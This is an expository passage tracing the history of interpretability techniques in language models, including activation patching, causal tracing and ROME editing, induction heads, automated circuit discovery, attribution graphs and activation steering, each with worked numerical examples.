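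recovery = (patched − Colosseum) / (Eiffel Tower − Colosseum) = (1.9 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.7

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it switched the output completely. Here a single activation accounts for 70 percent of the difference. Researchers normally repeat the patched run for every layer and position, and many pairs of prompts.

Besides activations from a second prompt, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists average activations, zeros, and activations from a run on a noisy input as possible replacements. Bereska and Gavves explain that patching from a successful run into a failing one tests whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour, while patching the other way tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ when either of two components can do a job alone, because restoring one rescues the answer but damaging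 one has little effect.

### A method from medical statistics

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. A drug might act on a disease directly, but also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Statisticians had worked on this problem since at least 1992, and in 2001 Judea Pearl gave the definitions that language researchers later adopted.

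In April 2020, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They criticized probes because a probe can find information that the model never uses. In their analysis, the prompt was the treatment, the model's output was the outcome, and a neuron or other component was the mediator, through which the prompt could affect the output.

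In a worked example from Vig and colleagues, the model completed the prompt "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" at 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", an operation known as activation patching. They called the resulting change the indirect effect. They could also measure a direct effect by changing the word to "man" while holding the neuron at its "nurse" value. Researchers can make these comparisons because they can rerun a model on the same sentence, whereas a medical trial can't give the same patient both treatments.

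The smallest standard GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, units that work in parallel within the attention layers. Vig and colleagues found that intervening on ten heads affected gender bias as much as intervening on all 144. In a model with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads. They traced a behaviour to particular components but did not try to work out how those components connect.

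The same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used patching to look for an algorithm in BERT. If children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Without the "not", the inference runs from flowers to plants. A simple procedure handles every such case: work out which word is more general, then reverse the answer if the sentence contains "not". The researchers trained BERT on examples of this kind and tested whether it followed the procedure. If it did, some activation should store the relation between the two words, and swapping that activation between two examples should reverse BERT's answer exactly when the relations differ.

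They called each swap an interchange intervention and made about 7 million of them at one location, one for every pair among their 2,678 examples. BERT behaved as the procedure predicts for every swap within several groups of examples, the largest containing 98. A group larger than 20 would almost never arise by chance. The title includes the word "partially" because even the largest group was less than 4 percent of the examples.

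This aim is close to reverse engineering, but Geiger and colleagues took it from elsewhere. They followed Hupkes and colleagues' work with diagnostic classifiers and borrowed the idea of an algorithmic level of explanation from the vision scientist David Marr's 1982 work. They cite none of the Circuits articles.

### ROME and the name "causal tracing"

Two years later, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching they named causal tracing to find where a model stores facts. They first ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that it usually no longer gave that answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run.

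Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or 47 percent of the loss. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts by editing a feed-forward layer in the region they had identified. Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the layer's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. Let k be the key for the Space Needle, and v a value that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

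W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying this matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, which lets the edit disturb other memories as little as possible. After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100 percent of test cases, after rounding, and in 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects, the correct answer was still more likely 75.4 percent of the time, slightly below the 78.1 percent before editing.

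Editing worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had picked out, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing result for a particular fact barely predicts which layer is best for editing it. So an edit can succeed even if tracing has not found where the model stores the fact.

The ROME paper credits causal mediation analysis to Pearl and to the gender bias paper by Vig and colleagues, and Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers. Later writers were less careful about credit. For example, *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites only Meng and colleagues for causal tracing and describes it as a technique often built on activation patching, as if patching were a separate invention.

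Activation patching has several names, which makes its origin easy to mistake. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls it a popular mechanistic interpretability technique and gives "causal tracing" as another name for it. That name leads back to the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Meng and colleagues added the version that damages the prompt with random noise, while the general method came from Vig's team, and Soulos and colleagues and Geiger's team used similar forms in 2020. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.

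### Attention heads and induction

The reverse-engineering program's first major work on language models relied mainly on algebra. Elhage and colleagues wanted to read an attention head's behaviour from its weights. Researchers usually describe a head with four matrices: query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues showed that the matrices matter only in pairs. The product of the query and key matrices determines how much each token attends to each earlier token. The product of the value and output matrices determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to:

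head's output = sum over tokens of (attention to token) × (output matrix × value matrix × token's vector)

Suppose a head gives "Sally" 0.8 of its attention and "Aunt" 0.2, and the second product turns their vectors into (2, 0) and (0, 1). The head then adds 0.8 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 0.2) to the residual stream.

In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, this separation lets researchers write the output as a sum of terms, one for each head plus one for the path that skips the heads. Each head's term works like a table of three-token patterns of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, raise the score of C." Researchers can compute the table from the weights without running the model on any text.

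In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A first-layer head copies information about each token into the vector at the next token, so the vector at "Sally" includes the information that "Aunt" came before. At the final "Aunt", a second-layer head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt", which is "Sally", and raises its score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues called the second head an induction head. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. A one-layer model can't implement it this way because it has no earlier head to supply information about the previous token.

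Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which they defined as predicting later tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured this by comparing a model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the improvement also came earlier or later.

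Switching off induction heads in small models without feed-forward layers removed much of their in-context learning, which is strong causal evidence. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later added some causal evidence for larger models. Switching off all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights to guessing on an artificial sequence task, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-weight model also became much worse, but still did better than chance.

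### The indirect-object circuit and automated discovery

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain a complete behaviour in GPT-2 small, a model that had not been simplified for the purpose. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model usually predicts "Mary". The team found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. For example, "name-mover" heads copy a name to the output, and "S-inhibition" heads stop them from copying the repeated name, John.

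Ordinary patching shows that a head matters, but describing a circuit also requires knowing which components affect which. Path patching tests whether head A directly affects head B by changing A's output only where B reads it. This is possible because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Suppose the starting vector is (1, 0), head A adds (0, 2) and another head adds (1, 1), so B reads (2, 3). On a different prompt, A would have added (3, 0). Path patching gives B the input (1, 0) + (3, 0) + (1, 1) = (5, 1), while other components still receive A's original output. If B then behaves differently, the connection between A and B matters.

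Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could do the task alone, whether it left out important heads, and whether it included unnecessary ones. The results supported the explanation but also showed gaps in it. Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets about one prompt in five wrong, which lets researchers compare successes with failures.

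Finding the circuit took a lot of manual work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect-object circuit, and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It represents the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flows of information between them as edges. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge it does the following:

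1. Replace the information that passes along the edge with information from a different prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's output now is from the original, usually by KL divergence.
3. Delete the edge if the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold. Otherwise keep it.

With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence from 0 to 0.01, but keeps the next edge if removing it would raise the divergence from 0.01 to 0.21. On a task that involves predicting a year later than one in the prompt, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It also recovered most of the other known circuits and produced an outline of one that predicts gendered pronouns.

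However, agreement with circuits that people found by patching is a limited test, because the algorithm uses patching too. Miller and colleagues (cited in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025) found that common measures of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how one removes the rest of the network.

### Attribution patching and TransformerLens

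Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each token of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs, and large models have far more components. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the output measure:

estimated effect = (saved activation − current activation) · gradient

If the saved activation is (1, 2), the current one is (0.5, 3) and the gradient is (2, −0.5), the estimate is 0.5×2 + (−1)×(−0.5) = 1.5. The estimate can be badly wrong when the two activations are far apart, because the gradient may change between them. Researchers therefore use it to find promising components and then check those with exact patching, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends.

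Neel Nanda, who had worked on the transformer circuits framework, described attribution patching in 2023, but the approximation it uses is much older. In 2016 Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues at Nvidia, who wanted smaller image networks, multiplied activations by gradients to estimate how much deleting a component would change a network's error. Some saliency methods multiply the gradient by the input to estimate how much each pixel matters. TCAV multiplies the gradient by a concept vector instead of the difference between two activations. Someone who already patched activations and knew any of this work could have found the shortcut without an interest in circuits.

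Nanda also created TransformerLens, a software library for circuit research. It loads openly available language models, names every internal activation, saves activations during a run, and lets users insert code to change them. These functions are just as useful for training probes, applying the logit lens or adding steering vectors, and researchers use the library for all three.

Patching didn't depend on the library. Vig's and Meng's teams wrote and published their own code, and standard machine learning software already let programmers intercept activations. The library saved people from writing their own code and gave newcomers a common set of tools and tutorials.

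### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that combined much of this work. Ameisen and colleagues described how to draw an attribution graph, which traces the steps from one prompt to one output token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use.

The nodes of an attribution graph are mostly learned features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. To get them, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers while using only a few features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. For Haiku they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. The procedure for a given prompt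 is then:

1. Replace the feed-forward layers with the imitation, and add correction terms, called error nodes, so that the result exactly matches the original model on this prompt.
2. Fix each head's attention, and the amount by which each layer rescales its input, at the values from the original run.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
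5. Group similar features by hand and label the groups.
6. Suppress or activate these groups in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

Fixing the attention makes the connections between features linear, an idea from Elhage and colleagues' framework. Each edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is exactly the sum of the edges leading into it. Suppose a "Texas" feature with activation 2 connects to a "say Austin" feature with weight 1.5, and a "capital" feature with activation 1 connects to it with weight 2. These edges contribute 3 and 2. If an error node contributes −0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 3 + 2 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the largest contribution comes from "Texas".

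This method takes far more work than is needed to detect or change something. A probe can show whether the activations contain information about Texas, and steering can change the answer without tracing the steps that led to it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the imitation takes about 210 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, for a model with 2 billion weights, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. According to Anthropic, understanding one takes a few hours, even for a short prompt. Each graph explains a single output, so the effort makes sense only for someone who wants to know the steps by which the model produced it.

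Sometimes the steps were very informative. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

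For the sum 36 + 59, one set of features tracked the approximate size of the answer and another tracked its last digit, and together they gave 95. In a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" became active before the second line began. The researchers could alter the rhyme by changing these features, but only at the line break. They found such features in about half the poems they studied.

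Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. In an 18-layer research model, the imitation's top prediction matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the model was very confident. The correction terms force agreement on the prompt under study, but they don't guarantee that the imitation reaches its answer in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model, the effects on other features had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. The graphs are therefore useful for generating hypotheses, but each hypothesis still needs its own test.

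Fixing the attention also limits what the graph can explain. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why a head attended to that earlier word. The method therefore misses the induction mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had explained in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is in a sense a regression.

Outside researchers can now make these graphs for open models, using software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used public tools to study Google's Gemma 2 2B. *ADAG* (2026), which labels graphs automatically, reports that Llama 3.1 8B answers the Dallas question through very similar steps, so the result is not limited to Anthropic's models or tools.

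### Uses outside circuit research

Patching has many uses besides finding circuits. Vig's team used it to study bias, and Meng's team used it to study facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) names three later methods for editing facts that build on ROME's findings, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the approach to Mamba, which is not a transformer. *Weight Patching* (2026) patches activations from a specialised model into the model it came from, to help locate what the extra training changed.

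Path patching and ACDC have hardly any use outside reverse engineering, since their output is a set of connections. People outside the program have studied induction heads, but as a discovery to explain rather than a tool to use. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites six earlier theoretical studies of how they form during training. In philosophy, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses an attribution graph of a medical diagnosis to argue that Claude connects a disease with its symptoms much as a doctor would. This argument depends on the connections in the graph, so a probe could not have replaced the graph.

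By publication date, patching came slightly after the reverse-engineering program, since Vig's and Geiger's papers appeared a month after *Zoom In*. But both teams had probably begun their work before *Zoom In* came out, and earlier researchers had come close to patching. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to adjust a language model's activations as it ran, which improved its grammar. In 2019 Zhao and Hastie applied mediation analysis to simpler machine learning models.

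Patching can be derived from saved activations and Pearl's definitions, without any finding about circuits. The evidence of independent invention is weaker than for probes, because Geiger and colleagues cite Vig's paper. But both papers came from outside the program, since Vig's team worked at Salesforce, Harvard and the Technion in Israel, and Geiger's at Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI. The closest link between the program and the early users of patching is financial. An AI alignment grant from the charity Open Philanthropy supported Meng and colleagues, as did the US defence research agency DARPA. The program did not create patching, but it made the method more precise through path patching and brought it to many more users through software and guides.

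The case that tools needed the reverse-engineering program is much stronger for the decomposition of attention heads, induction heads, path patching, ACDC and attribution graphs. People at Anthropic, Redwood or in the surrounding community built all of them after 2020 to find circuits. Geiger's work shows that others also wanted to find algorithms inside language models, so some form of circuit analysis might have emerged from language research anyway. It would probably have tested hypotheses that researchers already had, as Geiger's team did. Attribution graphs are for cases where nobody knows the steps in advance. The closest precursors that Ameisen and colleagues cite, by Dunefsky and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, were also attempts to find circuits.

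## Activation steering, 2015 to 2023: several teams reach the same method

Researchers mostly patch activations to test an explanation, whereas they steer a model to change what it writes. To steer, they add a vector to the model's activations. The vector doesn't depend on the prompt, so they can compute it once and apply it to any text.

### How steering works

A researcher who wants a language model to write more kindly might proceed as follows:

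1. Write a set of kind prompts and a matching set of unkind ones.
2. Run the model on both sets and save the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average activation for the unkind prompts from the average for the kind ones. This difference in means is the steering vector.
4. Multiply the vector by a number, α, that sets the strength.
5. Give the model a new prompt, and add the scaled vector to the activations at the same layer while the model writes its reply.

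If h is an activation and v is the steering vector, then

v = (average h over kind prompts) − (average h over unkind prompts)

steered h = h + αv

Suppose activations have three entries. Two kind prompts give (3, 1, 4) and (5, 1, 6), which average (4, 1, 5). Two unkind prompts give (1, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 6), which average (1, 2, 5). The steering vector is (4, 1, 5) − (1, 2, 5) = (3, −1, 0). The third entry varies from prompt to prompt but has the same average in both sets, so it is 0 in the steering vector.

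With α = 0.5, the researcher adds (1.5, −0.5, 0), which turns an activation of (1, 2, 5) into (2.5, 1.5, 5). If this is the last layer, and the output matrix has the columns (1, 0, 0) for "wonderful" and (0, 1, 0) for "awful", the score for "wonderful" rises from 1 to 2.5 and the score for "awful" falls from 2 to 1.5, so "wonderful" becomes the more likely output. In practice, researchers usually steer at a middle layer, and the later layers then process the changed activation.

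The subtraction removes only what the two sets share. If the kind prompts are also longer, the vector will partly represent length as well as kindness. Researchers find α by trial and error, because a small value may do nothing and a large one can make the text incoherent.

### Smiles, sentiment and grammar, 2015 to 2019

The earliest versions of the method changed pictures. An image generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. In 2015 Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala took the latent vectors for pictures of smiling women, subtracted those for women with neutral faces, and added those for men with neutral faces. The generator then drew smiling men. They averaged the vectors for three pictures of each kind because using only one gave unstable results. They presented the method as the picture version of the word arithmetic that turns "king" into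 "queen".

Tom White made the averaging systematic in 2016. He computed a "smile vector" by subtracting the mean latent vector of non-smiling faces from that of smiling faces. Adding more of this vector widened the smile, and subtracting it removed the smile. Adding it also made faces look less masculine, because the women in his photographs smiled more often than the men. White fixed this by balancing the two groups before averaging.

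In the same year, Paul Upchurch and colleagues applied a difference in means to the hidden layers of an image classifier. To make a face look older, they took the difference between the average activations for older and younger faces, added it to that face's activations, and searched for an image that would produce the result. Modern steering uses the same arithmetic, but their network did not continue running from the altered activations.

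The first well-known case of activation steering in a language model involved one neuron. In 2017 Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a network solely to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed that unit at a high or low value while the network wrote, the reviews came out positive or negative, respectively. The researchers had looked for sentiment in the activations but did not explain how the network computed it.

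In 2018, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam used a probe to correct a language model's grammar. Language models sometimes fail to retain whether a subject is singular or plural, and so produce the wrong verb form. The team trained a probe to read the subject's number from the hidden state. When the probe's prediction was wrong, they moved the hidden state in the direction that most reduced the probe's error, and the model then produced the right verb form more often.

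For a linear probe with weights w, that correction amounts to adding a multiple of w:

corrected h = h + η (y − p) w

Here y is the correct label (1 or 0), p is the probe's probability and η is the step size. The earlier example probe had w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, and gave the activation (0, 1) a probability of 0.18. If the correct label is 1 and η is 1, adding 0.82 × (1.5, −1) changes the activation to (1.23, 0.18) and raises the probability to 0.76. Two of Giulianelli's co-authors, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema, had developed diagnostic classifiers the year before, so the idea came directly from probing.

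In December 2019 Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues, most of them at Uber, published plug-and-play language models, a method for controlling the topic or tone of GPT-2's text without retraining it. A small "attribute model" scores how well the text fits the goal. This can be a list of words on the topic or a single-layer classifier with 100,000 times fewer weights than the language model. Before generating each token, the method calculates how to change the stored activations for the earlier tokens to raise the score, makes that change, and runs the language model again. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones so that the text stays fluent.

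Dathathri's team computed a new steering vector for every token, which made steering slow. They had adapted the idea from a method for controlling image generators.

### Subramani's steering vectors

The term "steering vector" comes from work on text generation. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) asked whether they could find, for any given sentence, a vector that would make GPT-2 write it without changing the model's weights. They added a random vector of 768 numbers to the model's activations, then adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the target sentence as probable as possible.

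They tried this on sentences of up to 128 tokens from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how much two texts overlap and reaches 100 for a perfect match.

| Where they added the vector | When | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Every token | 33.99 |
| Layer 6 of 12, after attention | Every token | 100.0 |
| Layer 6 of 12, after attention | First token only | 99.80 |
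| Just before the output matrix | Every token | 6.72 |

Adding a single vector in the middle of GPT-2 was enough to make it reproduce a whole sentence. To check whether the vectors were simply compressed copies of the text, the researchers repeated the test with shuffled sentences and with random tokens. GPT-2 reproduced shuffled sentences less accurately and random tokens least accurately, so the vectors must rely partly on what the model had learned about English.

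The next experiment is closer to current practice. Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, averaged each group, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made GPT-2 write "the desserts were very tasty". Subtracting twice the difference changed "the taste is excellent!" to "the taste is unpleasant", but subtracting 1.5 times the difference made the output repeat "bitter taste". Overall, the method did about as well as a system built for the task with labelled data, but not as well as the best systems.

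Subramani and colleagues were already adding a difference in means to a transformer's activations to change its tone. The main drawback was that they had to optimise each vector in the averages separately. Their paper places the work among methods for controlling text, including plug-and-play models and sentence autoencoders, and uses no result about circuits.

### An Othello board and a mouse in a maze

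In October 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues, mostly at Harvard, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data did not show the board, but non-linear probes could recover the contents of each square from the model's activations. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched a different board, and repeated the change at each later layer. The model then predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

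In March 2023 Neel Nanda showed that the procedure could be much simpler. Linear probes worked if they classified pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. Nanda could then flip a piece by adding or subtracting a probe's direction, although changing several pieces at once worked less well. This contribution to steering came from someone in the reverse-engineering program, but it was a better choice of labels rather than an explanation of how the network computes the board state.

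The same month, a team led by Alex Turner at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published a "cheese vector". The team studied a network of about 3.5 million weights that moves a mouse through a maze. During training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

Turner's team ran the network with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations wherever the mouse went. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the deciding fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect did not come from general disruption.

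The vector's effect was limited. Adding it instead of subtracting it did almost nothing, and a vector from one maze usually worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. Subtracting it therefore seems to have kept the network from detecting cheese at one location, rather than removing a general tendency to seek cheese.

The order of discovery matters for credit. Turner's team found the vector first, then looked at which parts of the network it affected. They identified 11 groups of activations that tracked the cheese's position, and found that setting a single activation in one group to a high value could often draw the mouse to a chosen spot. Steering led them to these components, but they still didn't understand how the rest of the network used them.

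Turner said the idea came from work on a "truth vector", probably contrast-consistent search by Burns and colleagues. His team tried the idea before reviewing the literature. Early in the project he gave the approach a 60 percent chance of working on language models, and in March he raised that to 65 percent, partly because he had since learned of related work. His note about the change is unusually good evidence that he had the idea before he had read most of the precursors.

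### "Love" minus "Hate"

In May 2023 Turner's team tried the same subtraction on GPT-2 XL and called it activation addition. Their paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), followed in August. The method needs only two short prompts. The researchers ran the model on "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations at layer 6, multiplied the difference by 5, and added it while the model continued "I hate you because". The steered model wrote that the person was beautiful and it wanted to be with them forever.

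The team reported choosing that example from 30 attempts. Most of their other examples were the best of three, and in an hour of trying they could not find a vector that made GPT-2 write in French. They therefore also measured effects that did not depend on picking good examples. They built a vector from the word "weddings" and compared its effect with that of putting "weddings" in front of the text. The table shows perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, as a fraction of its normal value.

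| Text | With the vector | With the word in front |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Sentences about shipping | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Adding the vector and putting the word at the front of the prompt both made the model better at predicting sentences about weddings. But the word made it 13 percent worse at predicting sentences about shipping, while the vector left those predictions almost unchanged, so steering has a different effect from inserting a word into the prompt.

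Turner's team named Subramani's paper as the closest earlier work on steering, and also discussed word vectors, smile vectors and plug-and-play models. They claimed only to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors made without optimisation. Avoiding optimisation made experiments much faster, since finding a vector took two runs of the model. They also remarked that they had not needed mechanistic interpretability to know what the "Love" vector did, because they had made it from the word "Love".

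Two other projects that spring came close to the method. Evan Hernandez and colleagues changed what the model GPT-J stated about an entity by adding a vector to its activations, though they trained a network to produce the vectors. Jack Merullo and colleagues instead found their vector by studying what one component does when a language model names capital cities. They found that a feed-forward layer adds a vector that changes "Poland" into "Warsaw", and that adding the same vector in an unrelated context changes "China" into "Beijing".

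### Inference-time intervention

The Othello work also led to a steering method for honesty, described in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, June 2023). The method was motivated by a result on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 7B could separate true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the questions. If the model contained the information but did not use it, pushing its activations towards "true" might make its answers more truthful.

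They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head. Many of these probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3 percent accurate. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and altered only those:

new head output = old head output + α σ θ

The direction θ has length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, so α is the number of standard deviations the method moves the head's output. For example, with σ = 0.2 and α = 15, the output moves 3 units along θ at every token.

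Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Strong steering can also make a model evasive, since "I have no comment" is always truthful, so Li and colleagues tuned the steering strength α on a score that also rewards informative answers. Steering scored higher on that measure than fine-tuning on the same small amount of data, but lower than putting a few good examples in the prompt, a method that could be combined with steering.

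They compared several choices of θ, and the difference in means worked better than the probe's weights. A direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for changing it, as in the earlier LEACE example, where x₁ was the sum of x₂ and an unreliable copy of the label. A probe there relies on x₁ − x₂, but the average activations of the two classes differ only in x₁. Steering along the probe's weights would therefore also change x₂, which is unrelated to the label.

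Readers of the forum announcement of *Inference-Time Intervention* questioned what the improvement meant. One estimated that the automatic judge misclassified perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the answers, and thought that much of the gain came from style. The steered model sounded more humble and cautious, which helps on questions designed to catch careless answers, so the vector might bring out the persona of a careful speaker instead of representing truth itself. Li and colleagues had not claimed otherwise. They stressed that TruthfulQA covers only part of what "truth" means, and did not claim to understand mechanistically what the method does inside the model.

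### Representation engineering and contrastive activation addition

By October 2023 the separate results had become a research area, which Zou and colleagues named "representation engineering" and gave a general procedure. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* describes the procedure's two parts. Reading finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, and control uses that direction to alter the model's behaviour.

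For the reading part, Zou and colleagues designed linear artificial tomography, a method named after brain imaging. To find a concept such as utility, they show the model a range of scenarios and ask it to consider the amount of utility in each. For something the model does, such as being honest, they use contrasting prompts, as described earlier. They then use principal component analysis, usually without labels, to find the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most.

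"Representation Engineering" (2023) describes three ways to steer a model. The simplest adds a direction found earlier by reading the model's activations, as other steering methods do. The second runs the model on two contrasting versions of the user's prompt and adds the difference between their activations, which suits the direction to that prompt but requires extra runs. The third trains a small set of additional weights to produce the same shift, so nothing has to be added while the model runs. The paper reports a gain of 18.1 percentage points in accuracy on TruthfulQA over the unsteered model, without using labelled answers.

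Zou and colleagues say they were inspired by a debate in neuroscience, where one school explains thought by the connections between individual neurons and another by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou's team associated circuits research with the first school and their own work with the second, as part of a broader argument for studying networks from the top down. They did not invent steering independently, since they cite Turner's team, *Inference-Time Intervention* and Burns and colleagues, and present their own methods as improvements.

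In December 2023, Nina Rimsky and colleagues, including Turner, published contrastive activation addition, a refinement that replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question, once with the letter for the wanted behaviour and once with the letter for its opposite. The method subtracts the activations at the second letter from those at the first, then averages the differences over all pairs to get a steering vector. The wanted answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, so the effect of the letters themselves should cancel out. Rimsky's team used these vectors to make Meta's Llama 2 more or less sycophantic, among other things.

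Many styles have no natural opposite, which makes it hard to choose the contrasting prompts. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) proposed subtracting the average activation over a sample of ordinary training text instead:

v = (average over target texts) − (average over training texts)

This removes whatever is common to all text and leaves what is special about the target.

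In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that whether a chat model refuses a request depends largely on a single direction in its activations.

### How independent were the teams?

Turner's team and Li's team reached nearly the same method within weeks of each other. Turner's team wrote that Li had developed it independently, and a commenter on Li's announcement also called it an "independent development" of activation addition. Li's June paper cites Turner's May results, so Li's team knew of them by the time of publication. But Li's experiments probably took longer than the few weeks between the two publications, and the method follows naturally from Li's earlier work with Othello.

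The teams shared a starting point. Li's announcement describes the method as a way to intervene with contrast-consistent search, and Turner had been thinking about a "truth vector". The fact that they reached the same method therefore shows mainly that steering was an easy step for anyone who had read about truth directions, which came from research on probes, not circuits.

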